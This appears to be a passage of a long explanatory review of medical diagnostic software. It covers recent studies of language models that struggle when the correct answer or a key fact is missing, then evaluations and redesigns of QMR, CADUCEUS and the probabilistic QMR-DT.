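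In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models answered both versions of these 68, with instructions to reason step by step.

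Every model did worse on the altered questions. The two models designed for extended reasoning fell the least, DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Llama-3.3-70B fell the most, from 81% to 43%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues interpreted the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns of answers instead of reasoning through the problem. Alternatively, the models may have learned that exam questions nearly always include the right answer, and so avoided "none" even when their medical reasoning was sound. Either habit would be a problem when a patient's disease is not on the list.

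The same problem appeared in a task closer to clinical work. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification*, from January 2026, had models label images of the inside of the bladder. When none of the named labels was right, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o chose "none" in only 9.5% to 27.3% of cases, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o3 did so in 45.5% of cases without worked examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o very rarely made the opposite error of choosing "none" when a named label was correct.

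Newer models can still fail to detect that something is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed facts about the patient rather than the right answer. It deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and collected replies from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models. In a sample of 50 replies, the stricter of two independent clinicians judged that 52% handled the gap appropriately, for example by acknowledging it or asking a question.

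Some of the shortened messages still contained enough information for a proper answer. But Afrasyab judged that 28 replies were to clinical messages that had lost relevant information, and approved of only 46% of those replies.

Current models also still have trouble when the correct answer is missing, at least on difficult questions in an unfamiliar format. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives a model several questions with one shared pool of answers and removes some of the correct answers, so the model has to leave those questions unanswered. On MedXpertQA-MM, which contains difficult medical questions with images, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best of the eleven models tested, but it answered 54% of the questions that had no correct answer in the pool. Its rate on the other five benchmarks ranged from 17% to 38%. The Qwen models answered at least 90% of the unanswerable questions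 on every benchmark.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* also tried a format closer to the one that Bedi and colleagues used. The models saw one question at a time, without the right answer among the options, and the instructions allowed them to choose none. The share of false answers ranged from 12% to 97.5% across the eleven models, so the best model did fairly well on this simpler version. Because the models and questions differ from those of Bedi and colleagues, it is not clear how much newer models have improved.

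Some of the failures may also be ordinary medical errors, because a model that could not answer the original question has little basis for detecting that the correct answer is missing. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) therefore also reports a separate score for the questions that a model answered correctly before the correct answer was removed. That score comes closer to measuring whether the model can reject a list of wrong answers.

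Step-by-step reasoning seems to help models reject a list of wrong answers. *CLEAR* (2026) replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above" in three sets of medical questions and tested 17 models. Most chose the new option more often when they reasoned first, and these gains were larger than the gains in ordinary accuracy. But when the option for rejecting the list was "I need assistance", reasoning did not consistently raise the models above chance. Asking for assistance is closer to what a physician should do with an illness that fits no known disease.

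## QMR tested on difficult cases and on hospital wards

The 1982 test excluded every patient with a major diagnosis missing from INTERNIST-1's knowledge base. Later tests of QMR included some patients of this kind, so they show how often the correct disease was missing from the knowledge base and how much difference that made. They are less informative about patients with several diseases at once. They also tested a different kind of output, because QMR mostly gave physicians lists to work with instead of a conclusion.

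### What QMR offered a physician

INTERNIST-1 consultations were slow, and only people with an account on a shared research computer at Stanford University could run them directly. QMR ran on the physician's own computer and produced results in seconds or a few minutes.

At its simplest, QMR served as an electronic textbook. According to Miller, a physician could ask for the most common findings in a disease, the findings that best confirmed a suspicion of lupus, or the diseases that most resembled acute gout. A physician could also enter a few findings and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood, QMR listed 135, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, first. QMR could also still analyze a full case in much the way INTERNIST-1 had.

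The physician could also propose a diagnosis and ask for a critique. QMR then showed which of the patient's findings the disease explained, which expected findings the patient lacked, and which findings to check next. Another function screened for complications. For diabetes, it listed findings that would reveal damage to the eyes, kidneys or coronary arteries.

A published example shows how a critique could help with an illness that the knowledge base had split into several profiles. A 30-year-old woman had joint pain, fever, a rash across the cheeks, visible blood in the urine and several other findings typical of lupus. QMR listed 38 diseases, with lupus first at 214 points and hemolytic uremic syndrome, a disorder that damages the kidneys and blood cells, second at 208. When asked about lupus, QMR marked the blood in the urine and a raised creatinine level, a sign of poor kidney function,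 as not fitting the disease. It then suggested lupus nephritis, the kidney form of lupus, as a related diagnosis.

INTERNIST-1 used the links between the forms of lupus only after it had diagnosed one of them. In QMR, a physician who suspected lupus could follow the link immediately. But the physician had to choose lupus from a list on which it led by only six points, and also had to judge whether two diseases on the list were alternative diagnoses or whether the patient might have both.

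The tests below did not all use the same version of QMR. In a 2016 chapter, Miller explains that the commercial version and the Pittsburgh team's research version were identical in 1990 but developed independently after that.

### Four programs on 105 difficult cases

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, compared QMR with three other internal medicine programs, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case using the vocabulary supplied by the program's developer, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each case.

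Heathfield (1995) describes the cases in more detail in *Decision Support Systems*, a review of that year's research. They covered the major organ systems equally, and each had one diagnosis designated as correct. A definitive test or an autopsy established that diagnosis where possible, and otherwise the experts agreed on it.

| Measure | Result for the four programs |
|---|---|
| Cases whose correct diagnosis was in the knowledge base | 73% to 91% |
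| Cases whose correct diagnosis was on the program's list | 52% to 71% |
| Average share of the program's diagnoses that were relevant | 19% to 37% |
| Share of the experts' original list that the program suggested | Less than half, on average |
| Relevant diagnoses the experts had not originally considered | About two per case, on average |

No program did best on every measure. In a list of twenty diagnoses, only about four to seven would have been relevant. The programs' best result was adding two useful diagnoses per case, since their developers meant them to jog a physician's memory. Heathfield points out, though, that these additions were not highly likely diagnoses, only ones the experts agreed were worth considering.

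The figures also limit how many of the failures can be explained by diseases missing from the knowledge bases. The lowest-scoring program found 52% of all the diagnoses, and its knowledge base covered at least 73%. It therefore found at most 71% of the diagnoses in its knowledge base (0.52 ÷ 0.73), and at least 44% of the diagnoses it missed were in its knowledge base. The best program found 71% of all the diagnoses and covered at most 91%, so it found at least 78% of those in its knowledge base. These limits are wide because the published ranges do not show which program had which coverage.

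All four programs failed to list the correct diagnosis in nine cases. Three diagnoses were missing from all four knowledge bases. If each of these belonged to a single case, then in the other six cases at least one program had the disease in its knowledge base but did not list it. Heathfield objected that the 1994 paper did not comment further on the three missing diagnoses, which makes it hard to judge how serious the gap was. A common disease missing from four commercial programs would be much more worrying than an extremely rare one.

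Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) analyzed the same cases further in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* and found that all four programs were more likely to list the correct diagnosis if it was in the knowledge base, which had to be true to some extent. They also found that whether a program listed the correct diagnosis was not related to how many diagnoses it suggested. A longer list has more chances to include the right disease, but a program may also produce a long list because the findings are vague, which makes the right disease harder to find.

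The comparison provides little evidence about how well the programs handle coexisting diseases, because each case had only one correct diagnosis. A program could get full credit for diagnosing a patient's pneumonia even if it missed the patient's heart failure. The experts' longer lists do not solve this problem, because they contained reasonable possibilities rather than diseases the patient was known to have.

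### Patients on hospital wards

In 1989 Richard Bankowitz, Miller and colleagues published a prospective evaluation of a diagnostic consultation service that used QMR for hospital patients. They also published a paper on how the service affected resident doctors' diagnostic strategy.

Miller (2002), in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, cites the evaluation when recommending a way to test programs on undiagnosed patients. Researchers enroll the patients and follow them closely for a long time, until objective criteria set in advance establish a diagnosis. If no diagnosis meets the criteria by the end of follow-up, they drop the case.

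This design removes a serious weakness of the 1982 test, because nobody can choose terms to fit a diagnosis that nobody knows yet. But dropping the unresolved cases may have excluded patients who had an unusual form of a known disease that never met the criteria, or a disease that doctors had not yet recognized. If the program had confidently named a wrong disease for one of these patients, the error would not have lowered its score.

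The fullest published account of QMR's performance on hospital patients is a 1999 study from Foothills Hospital in Calgary. The researchers reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients admitted to a teaching unit between 1991 and 1993. They kept the 154 who had come in for investigation of an undiagnosed illness that had begun in the previous six months, and whose final diagnosis had objective proof.

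Two physicians summarized the charts, leaving out the admitting doctors' impressions. Two others, who were familiar with QMR but not expert in it, each entered the findings into the program independently, without knowing the diagnoses. They had only the information available when a specialist first saw the patient. A case counted as a success if the correct diagnosis was among QMR's first five, which the researchers considered a practical number for a clinician to investigate.

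One physician succeeded in 62 of the 154 cases (40%) and the other in 56 (36%). In 17 cases the disease was not in the knowledge base. Without those, the success rates were 45% and 41%. The correct diagnosis came first in 23% of all cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 65%. Averaging the two physicians' results gives a rough picture of where the correct diagnoses ended up:

| Position of the correct diagnosis | Patients per 100 |
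|---|---|
| Among the first five | 38 |
| Lower on the list | 27 |
| In the knowledge base but not on the list | 24 |
| Not in the knowledge base | 11 |

Missing diseases account for less than a fifth of the failures. The 154 patients had 73 different diagnoses, and 16 of these were not in the knowledge base. Those 16 diagnoses accounted for only 17 patients, so almost every missing disease affected one person. Writing the 16 profiles, at two to four weeks each, would have taken 32 to 64 weeks. If QMR had then found these diseases as often as the others, the first physician's success rate would have risen from 40% to about 45%.

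Most of the failures came from the findings or from how QMR used them. One patient, a 42-year-old woman with ten days of nausea, aching muscles, fever, headache and lower abdominal pain, had a tubo-ovarian abscess, a pocket of infection around the ovary and fallopian tube. QMR ranked it 156th in a list of more than 200. The disease was in the knowledge base, but her symptoms fitted many other diseases. A gynecologist might have ranked the abscess higher because of her age and the location of the pain, but would still have needed an examination or a scan to diagnose it.

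Another patient, a 54-year-old man, had long-standing diabetes with multiple complications and then developed a second disease. For three days he had had arthritis, fever, night sweats and increasing drowsiness. The correct diagnosis was a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus* bacteria that had also infected a joint. QMR listed 85 possible diagnoses, but not this one. The researchers wrote that a clinician would have recognized the signs of a body-wide infection immediately.

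This failure resembles INTERNIST-1's slow start on the patient with leptospirosis. It is harder to say whether the diabetes caused the error in Calgary. Complications of the diabetes may have produced findings that favored other diseases, but the new symptoms were also nonspecific, so QMR might have missed the infection even in a patient without diabetes.

QMR could diagnose a rare disease correctly if the findings were distinctive. A 75-year-old man had a soft mass on the chest wall, a cough, fever and several abnormalities on a chest X-ray. QMR listed the correct diagnosis first: thoracic actinomycosis, an uncommon bacterial infection. The researchers attributed QMR's low success rate on rare diseases mainly to their absence from its knowledge base.

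### The effect of who enters the case, and when

The two physicians in Calgary had similar success rates, with 62 and 56 successes, but their results differed for at least six patients and possibly many more. Both worked from the same summaries, which removed one source of variation, since physicians using QMR on their own would also have had to decide which facts in the chart mattered.

In 1987 Bankowitz, Blumenfeld and Miller of the Pittsburgh team examined how users varied in abstracting printed case histories and entering them into QMR. A 1991 study by the team measured how closely a physician and a physician's assistant agreed when selecting QMR terms.

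Two users can enter only true findings from the same chart and still get very different scores for the same disease. For example, a chart might record that a patient with a long history of alcoholism was drinking until last week, has jaundice and dark urine, and has not vomited. If one user enters chronic alcoholism, recent drinking, jaundice and dark urine, alcoholic hepatitis scores 10 + 10 + 4 + 4 = 28 on INTERNIST-1's scale. If another enters chronic alcoholism, jaundice and the absence of vomiting, it scores 10 + 4 − 15 = −1, which is 29 points lower.

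The amount of information entered affected QMR's performance more than the choice of user did in Calgary. In a test on 27 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, QMR listed the correct diagnosis among its first five in 93% of cases. The tester had entered everything known by the end of each case, including test results. The Calgary researchers thought this explained much of the gap between 93% and their own 36% to 40%, because they had entered only what was known at the start. They also pointed out that physicians need help early and are unlikely to consult a computer once the diagnosis is clear.

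A program tested on complete case records will also seem better at recognizing atypical illness than it would be when patients arrive, before all the signs have appeared and the tests are done.

QMR also required training. The Pittsburgh team gave free copies to physicians who attended three half-days of tutorials at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. Miller recalls that the physicians expected functions QMR did not have and had not imagined some of the functions it offered. Even highly capable clinicians could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. They needed to enter their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that sales of the commercial version eventually faltered because buyers got too little of this training.

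An evaluation with expert users may therefore overstate what an ordinary buyer could achieve. The 1996 study of how well QMR handled timing had experienced users enter its cases, but the Calgary study deliberately did not.

### Testing the physician and the program together

Miller argued from QMR's dependence on its users that users, not systems, solve diagnostic problems. In a 1996 editorial passage that he quoted in 2002, he wrote that the ultimate question was therefore whether "the user plus the system is better than the unaided user" at a particular task. On this view, how often a program's list includes the correct diagnosis is at best an indirect measure of its value, because the listing does not help a physician who has already thought of the diagnosis or who overlooks it among a hundred others.

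In *Evaluating Evaluations of Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1996), Miller argued that evaluators should consider which of a system's functions the user intends to use. The ranked lists that Berner and colleagues scored do not show how well QMR could critique a diagnosis or screen for complications. Those functions may have been more useful to a physician who already suspected the main disease and was worried about a second one.

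Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, objected that most studies had emphasized the accuracy of the computer alone. They tested QMR and one other program at several sites by having clinicians use the software directly on a set of difficult cases, and measured how much the consultation improved the clinicians' own diagnostic hypotheses. The results therefore included the effects of entering the case and interpreting the output, which the 1994 comparison had left out.

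But a test of the physician and program together can hide the program's own errors. Suppose a group of physicians correctly diagnoses 50 of 100 difficult cases unaided. With the program, they correct ten of their mistakes, but it also leads them to abandon four correct diagnoses. Their total rises to 56, and a comparison of the totals shows only the improvement of six. It does not show the four patients whose diagnosis got worse, or the cases in which the program's list was wrong and the physicians ignored it.

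Errors of the second kind do no harm if the user is skilled enough to notice them. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the relevant information and ignore the rest. A less experienced physician might accept a list that explains all the findings with one disease and stop looking for a second. The researchers would not have discovered this risk if they had tested the program only with experts.

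Most of these errors would be visible if studies recorded the physician's diagnosis before the consultation, the program's list, and the physician's diagnosis afterwards. An evaluation of a later program for heart disease did part of this. The physicians caring for the patients entered the cases themselves, and the researchers compared both the physicians' diagnoses and the program's with the final ones. They could then see which diagnosis was more accurate, given the same facts.

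Miller did not think that user studies should replace tests of the program alone. In his history of the project, he considered it appropriate to begin with artificial cases, or preferably real cases in an artificial setting, to avoid exposing patients to a dangerous program. He thought tests in real care should follow once the program was more mature. The two kinds of test measure different things, and the errors of INTERNIST-1 would have been much harder to trace if the 1982 test had measured only how much the program helped its users.

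Both kinds of test need a correct answer to score against, and for atypical patients there may not be one. Miller gives the example of a case with fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain, which a computer generated from its profile of lupus. A panel of experts might decide that Lyme disease was the best diagnosis. Miller argues that a true expert would refuse to name either disease, because the findings are too nonspecific to support any particular diagnosis.

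Surgery or a scan could later prove that the woman in Calgary had an abscess, but her first symptoms may not have been enough to diagnose it. Ranking the abscess 156th may have been poor, or it may have fairly reflected how little anyone knew at that point, but the study counted it as a failure either way.

### Multi-disease and atypical cases in the results

Neither the 1994 comparison nor the Calgary study reported separate results for patients with several diseases. The seven scores that Berner and colleagues analyzed in 1996 cover the knowledge base, the correct diagnosis, and the quality and length of the list, but not the number of diseases the patient had. The Calgary researchers wrote that coexisting diseases were a special challenge for QMR and might have lowered its success rate, but they did not report how many of the 154 patients had them or how often QMR succeeded with those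 patients. Friedman and colleagues studied how much clinicians improved, and the 1989 ward service mainly offers a better way to establish the correct diagnosis.

Only the 1996 timing study compared cases by number of diseases, and its estimate was too imprecise to show whether QMR did worse on cases with more diseases.

The results for atypical illness are no clearer, because the researchers selected cases that were difficult or undiagnosed, not necessarily atypical. The man with actinomycosis, for example, had a rare disease with distinctive findings, and QMR ranked it first. Testing QMR on atypical illness would require patients with a known disease whose usual findings are missing or misleading. The 24 in every 100 Calgary patients whose disease was in the knowledge base but not on the list probably include some such patients. But they could also include patients with typical findings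 and incomplete charts, and the study did not separate the two.

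## Attempts at repair: CADUCEUS, QMR and a probabilistic version

QMR was one of two responses to the faults that the 1982 test exposed. According to Miller, the Pittsburgh project split in the mid-1980s. Pople and his colleagues worked on a program that would reason better about complicated cases, while Miller and Myers kept the knowledge base in its existing form and built tools that left more of the reasoning to the physician. A third group, mostly at Stanford University, later turned the same knowledge base into a probabilistic model.

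### CADUCEUS and its chains of causes

Pople first called his program INTERNIST-II and then renamed it CADUCEUS. Unlike INTERNIST-1, it would store the steps by which a disease causes a finding.

In INTERNIST-1, jaundice was linked directly to every disease that could cause it. In CADUCEUS, jaundice would be linked to an excess of one of two forms of bilirubin in the blood, conjugated (already processed by the liver) or unconjugated. Blocked bile flow or failing liver cells could cause an excess of conjugated bilirubin, and several diseases could cause either of these. In Pople's simplified example, eight diseases can cause jaundice, but it has only two immediate causes, which a simple blood test can generally distinguish. Routine liver tests may then distinguish blocked bile flow from failing liver cells. The program could therefore rule out many diseases before a biopsy was needed. These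 intermediate states would also reduce the double counting of related findings.

CADUCEUS would also classify each disease in as many ways as were useful. Viral hepatitis, for example, would appear under both liver inflammation and viral infection. Pople pointed out that INTERNIST-1's groups of competing diseases lasted only for the case at hand, so nobody could store advice on how to investigate them. A permanent category such as liver disease could include such advice, and some findings would point directly to the category. An enlarged liver, for instance, shows that the liver or bile ducts are involved, though it does not prove any particular disease.

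### Pople's dilemma

A program needs causal detail to check an explanation, for example to check whether a patient's vomited blood could have come from varices. But Pople found that "unifying gestalts may fail to emerge" if the program had to work through all the detail, meaning it could miss the one disease behind several findings.

Pople's example is a patient who is pale and jaundiced. Cirrhosis can cause both. One route to the pallor is long: cirrhosis raises the pressure in the portal vein, the pressure produces varices, the varices bleed, and severe bleeding sends the patient into shock. If the program had to confirm each state before considering its causes, it would not get from pallor to cirrhosis until it had established that the patient was in shock. Even Pople's small diagram had nine routes from pallor to cirrhosis, and he expected some routes in a full version to have a dozen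 steps or more. INTERNIST-1 avoided this difficulty because it left out the steps and listed both findings in the profile of cirrhosis.

Pople's solution was to add shortcuts, which he called planning links. Pallor and jaundice, for example, would each have a link directly to the category of liver and bile-duct disease. When two links met, the program would propose a common cause and then search the detailed steps underneath to check it. This check was needed because a link meant only that at least one disease in the category could cause the finding, so two findings might both be linked to liver disease even though no single liver disease caused both.

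### Taking back an explanation

CADUCEUS would keep several competing accounts of a case at once. Pople describes a patient with pallor, bleeding in the gut, raised bilirubin and portal hypertension. The first account treats these as four separate problems, others connect some of them, and the most unified connect all four. The program would generally investigate the simplest accounts first but treat each connection as provisional.

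Any account in which portal hypertension causes the bleeding requires the patient to have varices. If an examination of the esophagus found none, CADUCEUS would discard every such account. In Pople's example, that would eliminate the three most unified accounts. The program would then turn to accounts in which the bleeding is a separate problem, perhaps caused by an ulcer.

This design directly addresses wrong attribution and conclusions the program could not undo. But Pople was describing a plan, illustrated with small pieces of medical knowledge simplified for the purpose. He was still considering several ways to score the competing accounts, such as counting the separate problems or looking at the weakest causal link.

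### Why Myers stopped

Pople had hoped to extract some of the new structure automatically from the existing knowledge base. This failed partly because the disease profiles left out the intermediate steps between diseases and findings, and only someone with medical expertise could put them back. By 1986 the knowledge base contained 40,740 connections between diseases and findings, and many of them might have needed a chain of causes added.

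Myers became frustrated with the amount of work, which grew because published studies described the findings of a disease inconsistently. Miller recalls Myers saying that he had already spent a person-decade on the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base and did not have another person-century left in his lifetime for Pople's version.

In a different project in the late 1980s, Parker and Miller added causal knowledge to the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base to generate simulated patients. Miller's history reports no test of CADUCEUS's diagnostic accuracy, so it is unknown whether the shortcuts would have solved Pople's dilemma in a knowledge base of realistic size.

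### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

Miller wrote much of QMR with Fred Masarie, a physician. In their 1990 paper, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, they argued that early developers had chosen too ambitious a model of diagnostic support, and that this helped explain why so few people used their programs. In that model, a physician handed over the whole case and waited for an answer, as if consulting an oracle. Miller later explained that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, and that they usually need help with part of it.

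This was also a practical way to handle some of the errors that CADUCEUS was meant to fix. A physician who knows that a patient has no varices can ignore QMR's suggestion that portal hypertension caused the bleeding. The physician can also notice that a symptom is new, or that a mass is pressing on the stomach from behind, even if QMR's 500 disease profiles contain no information about timing or anatomy.

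This approach is weak when the physician misunderstands the case. QMR could produce a broad list of diagnoses from the findings, but a physician who wrongly believed that liver disease explained everything could use QMR to critique only liver diseases, or could enter only the findings that seemed relevant. Unlike INTERNIST-1, QMR could not commit to a wrong diagnosis early and then discard the contrary evidence, but a physician using it still could.

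The two approaches did overlap, because Pople also wanted physicians to be able to enter their own interpretation of a case into CADUCEUS and get a critique of it.

### Several diseases in one QMR suggestion

QMR dropped INTERNIST-1's cycle of concluding a disease, removing its findings and starting again. It scored the diseases once and then offered the physician other ways to explore the case. QMR therefore kept findings shared by more than one disease, but it did not work through a patient's problems one after another.

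The Relationships function, which Miller and Masarie described in 1992, partly made up for this. The physician entered a few findings of concern, and QMR searched for the disease or set of closely related diseases that best fitted them. In the earlier example of the patient with fever and a heart murmur, QMR ranked a single disease first, but its list also included rheumatoid arthritis complicated by both Felty's syndrome, which enlarges the spleen, and the anemia that often accompanies chronic disease. INTERNIST-1 could have reached that combination only by diagnosing one of the three conditions first and then following the links to the others.

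The function was most useful for diseases that the knowledge base linked, and would help less with a patient who had two unrelated illnesses. The 1992 paper evaluated the function, but Miller's history gives no figures from that evaluation. Miller returned to the subject in *A heuristic approach to the multiple diagnoses problem* (1997).

In the 1980s, James Reggia and colleagues approached the diagnosis of multiple diseases through set covering, the search for a small set of diseases that together explain all the findings. Raymond Reiter and Johan de Kleer worked on a related problem in machines, where a diagnosis is a minimal set of faulty parts that would account for the machine's behavior. Listing all the possible sets can take a very long time. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Candidates and Symptom Clusterings for Multidisorder Diagnosis* describes a faster method that works with clusters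 of symptoms. In preliminary tests on the INTERNIST/QMR knowledge base, it gave a nearly exponential improvement in speed over methods that generated the sets directly, but these results don't show whether the diagnoses were right.

### A probabilistic version of QMR

In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) replaced the scores with probabilities. They called the result QMR-DT, for "decision theoretic", because they planned to add a way to weigh the costs and benefits of tests and treatments. QMR-DT contained 534 diseases and 4,040 findings from the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base.

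The model needed a starting probability for each disease. Shwe and colleagues estimated these from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from US hospitals in 1984, with adjustments for age and sex. The highest was 2%, for asthma, angina and diabetes, and the lowest was 0.002%. They also needed the probability that each disease would cause each of its findings, which they got by translating the old frequency weights:

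| Frequency weight | Probability that the disease causes the finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 98.5% |

The model did not use evoking strengths. It worked out how strongly a finding suggested a disease from these probabilities.

When a patient has several diseases, QMR-DT combines their effects with a rule known as a noisy-OR. Each disease gets an independent chance to cause the finding, and the finding is absent only if all of them fail. The model also includes a "leak", which is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason, such as a false-positive test or a disease outside the model. If the patient's diseases cause the finding with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

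P(finding present) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

This rule made it possible to consider any combination of diseases without recording a separate probability for each one. Shwe and colleagues made several other simplifications:

- **Independent diseases.** Having one disease did not change the starting probability of another. This is wrong for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that makes heart failure much more likely. INTERNIST-1 had links for such pairs, but the QMR-DT model left them out.
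- **Independent findings.** Once the patient's diseases were known, one finding gave no information about another. An overactive parathyroid gland breaks this rule, because it can cause both muscle weakness and constipation by raising the level of calcium in the blood.
- **Present or absent only.** Neither diseases nor findings had degrees of severity.
- **Findings as effects.** Apart from age and sex, the model treated every finding as something that a disease caused. A history of smoking therefore counted as an effect of a heart attack.

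Treating every finding as an effect keeps the mistake behind the low-potassium case. Related findings are also still double counted, because the model treats them as independent. Suppose a disease causes three signs of raised bilirubin, each with a probability of 50%, and each sign has a leak probability of 1%. Each sign then multiplies the odds of the disease by about 50, so together they multiply the odds by about 130,000, even though all three may reflect one disturbance.

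### One finding with two possible causes

A small example shows what the probabilities add. A patient has a finding that disease A causes 80% of the time and disease B causes 50% of the time. The starting probability is 1% for disease A and 2% for disease B, and the leak is 1%.

| Patient has | Probability beforehand | Probability of the finding | The two multiplied | Probability given the finding |
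|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 0.9702 | 0.010 | 0.00970 | 0.350 |
| A only | 0.0098 | 0.802 | 0.00786 | 0.283 |
| B only | 0.0198 | 0.505 | 0.01000 | 0.360 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.901 | 0.00018 | 0.006 |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.02774. The probability of A is 0.283 + 0.006, or about 0.29, and the probability of B is about 0.37. There is also a 35% chance that the patient has neither disease. Without the leak, that chance would be zero.

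Now suppose another test proves that the patient has B. The probability of A falls from 0.29 to about 0.02, because B is enough to explain the finding. This resembles what INTERNIST-1 did when it removed an explained finding, but 0.02 is still almost twice A's starting probability, so the finding still counts slightly in A's favor.

That small remainder can matter when more evidence arrives. Suppose the patient also has a second finding that A causes half the time and B never causes, with a leak probability of 1%. The probability of A then rises to about 48%. It would be only about 34% if the model had discarded the first finding after establishing B, as INTERNIST-1 would have done.

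### What the leak could and could not cover

The size of the leak came from the import weights. For each of 44 findings, Blackford Middleton, a physician on the team, estimated how likely it was that an important disease had caused the finding in a patient who had it. The fitted estimates rose from 39% for findings of import 1 to 92% for those of import 5. Findings with less need of an explanation therefore had larger leaks. If the diseases in the model caused a finding in 2% of patients, for instance, the leak would be about 3% for import 1 and 0.2% for import 5. A fast heartbeat had the largest leak, at 15%.

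The leak was at best a weak remedy for missing diseases. Its calculation assumed that the knowledge base already contained all the important diseases, but the knowledge base had 534 of the roughly 750 that its developers thought there were. The leak therefore allowed for false positives and minor diseases, but did not specifically account for the 200 or so important diseases still missing.

The leak also treated each finding separately, whereas a missing disease causes several findings together. In the earlier example, an unlisted disease causes six findings, and the wrong disease, K, could explain four of them. Suppose each finding has a leak of 1%, K has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, and K causes each of its four findings 20% of the time. If K is the only candidate, its probability rises above 99%, even though it leaves two findings unexplained. K makes each of the four findings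 about 21 times as likely as the leak alone does, and together these increases outweigh K's low starting probability. In this example, QMR-DT would be as prone as INTERNIST-1 to choosing the wrong disease.

### The cost of considering every combination

With 534 diseases, there are 2⁵³⁴ possible combinations. Shwe and colleagues calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to check them all. David Heckerman, a member of the team, described a faster exact algorithm in *A Tractable Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*. The algorithm took about a minute on a personal computer for a case with nine positive findings, but the time grew exponentially with the number of positive findings.

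For larger cases, the team estimated the probabilities by simulation. The program drew combinations of diseases at random, favoring the more promising ones, and weighted each combination by how well it predicted the findings. It did this 40,000 times per case, which took an average of 94 minutes, compared with 5 to 20 seconds for QMR.

### How QMR-DT compared with QMR

In the second part of the paper, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) compared the two programs on cases that the publisher of *Scientific American Medicine* had written for physicians' continuing education. They rejected 21 of the 62 cases because the diagnosis was missing from one of the knowledge bases, and another three because the patient had more than one disease. They used 15 of the remaining cases during development and kept the other 23 for the test.

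The table shows how many of the 23 correct diagnoses each version ranked near the top. Besides QMR and QMR-DT, it includes a version that assumed each patient had exactly one disease, and a version of QMR-DT that gave every finding the same leak of 0.001%.

| Position of the correct diagnosis | QMR | QMR-DT | One disease assumed | Same small leak for all findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
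| Top 5 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| Top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 16 |
| Top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 | 16 |

(Middleton and colleagues' own summary puts 21 of QMR's diagnoses in the top five, but their case-by-case ranks add up to 20.)

They described QMR-DT's performance as comparable to QMR's. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 23 cases could have detected only a large difference. QMR had a slight advantage because its newer vocabulary had terms for some findings that QMR-DT could only approximate. On the other hand, QMR's developers meant it to be used interactively, and nobody used it that way in the test.

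The leak made a clearer difference, and replacing the estimated leaks with one very small value significantly worsened the rankings. The correct diagnosis fell from 1st to 352nd in a case of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, and from 9th to 106th in a case of Legionnaires' disease. With a leak this small, a finding that the correct disease does not explain becomes almost impossible, so some other disease that does explain it ranks higher. This is good evidence that a diagnostic program needs a realistic allowance for unexplained findings. It does not show whether the leaks had to differ between findings, because the single value was also much smaller than the average estimated leak, 0.18%.

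All 23 patients in the test had a single disease, so it provides no evidence that QMR-DT was better at diagnosing several diseases in one patient, which was the main advantage of its design. The version that assumed a single disease did slightly better than the full model. Middleton and colleagues also ran QMR-DT on clinicopathological conference cases, some with several coexisting diseases. In many of these cases, two runs of the simulation gave noticeably different probabilities. A modified simulation produced consistent results, but Middleton and colleagues did not report how often those results were correct.

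### Which errors the repairs addressed

| Error in INTERNIST-1 | CADUCEUS (planned) | QMR | QMR-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting a finding to the wrong disease | Checks the causal steps and can withdraw the credit | Leaves the decision to the physician | Weighs all the listed causes together, but still treats risk factors as effects |
| Working on one problem at a time | Compares accounts of the whole illness | Suggests sets of related diseases | Considers any combination, but ignores links between diseases |
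| Counting related findings separately | Groups them under a shared bodily state | Leaves this to the physician | Not addressed |
| Ignoring time, anatomy and severity | Intended to represent all three | Relies on the physician and the wording of the findings | Not addressed |
| Missing diseases | Not addressed | Adds new profiles | Adds a leak, with the limits described above |

It is much harder to say which errors became less common. CADUCEUS has no reported test results. The ward studies of QMR and the comparison with QMR-DT measured how highly each program ranked the correct diagnosis, but did not sort the failures by cause the way Miller and colleagues had in 1982. The leak is the only repair with direct experimental support, and that support concerns stray findings in patients whose disease was already in the program's knowledge base.

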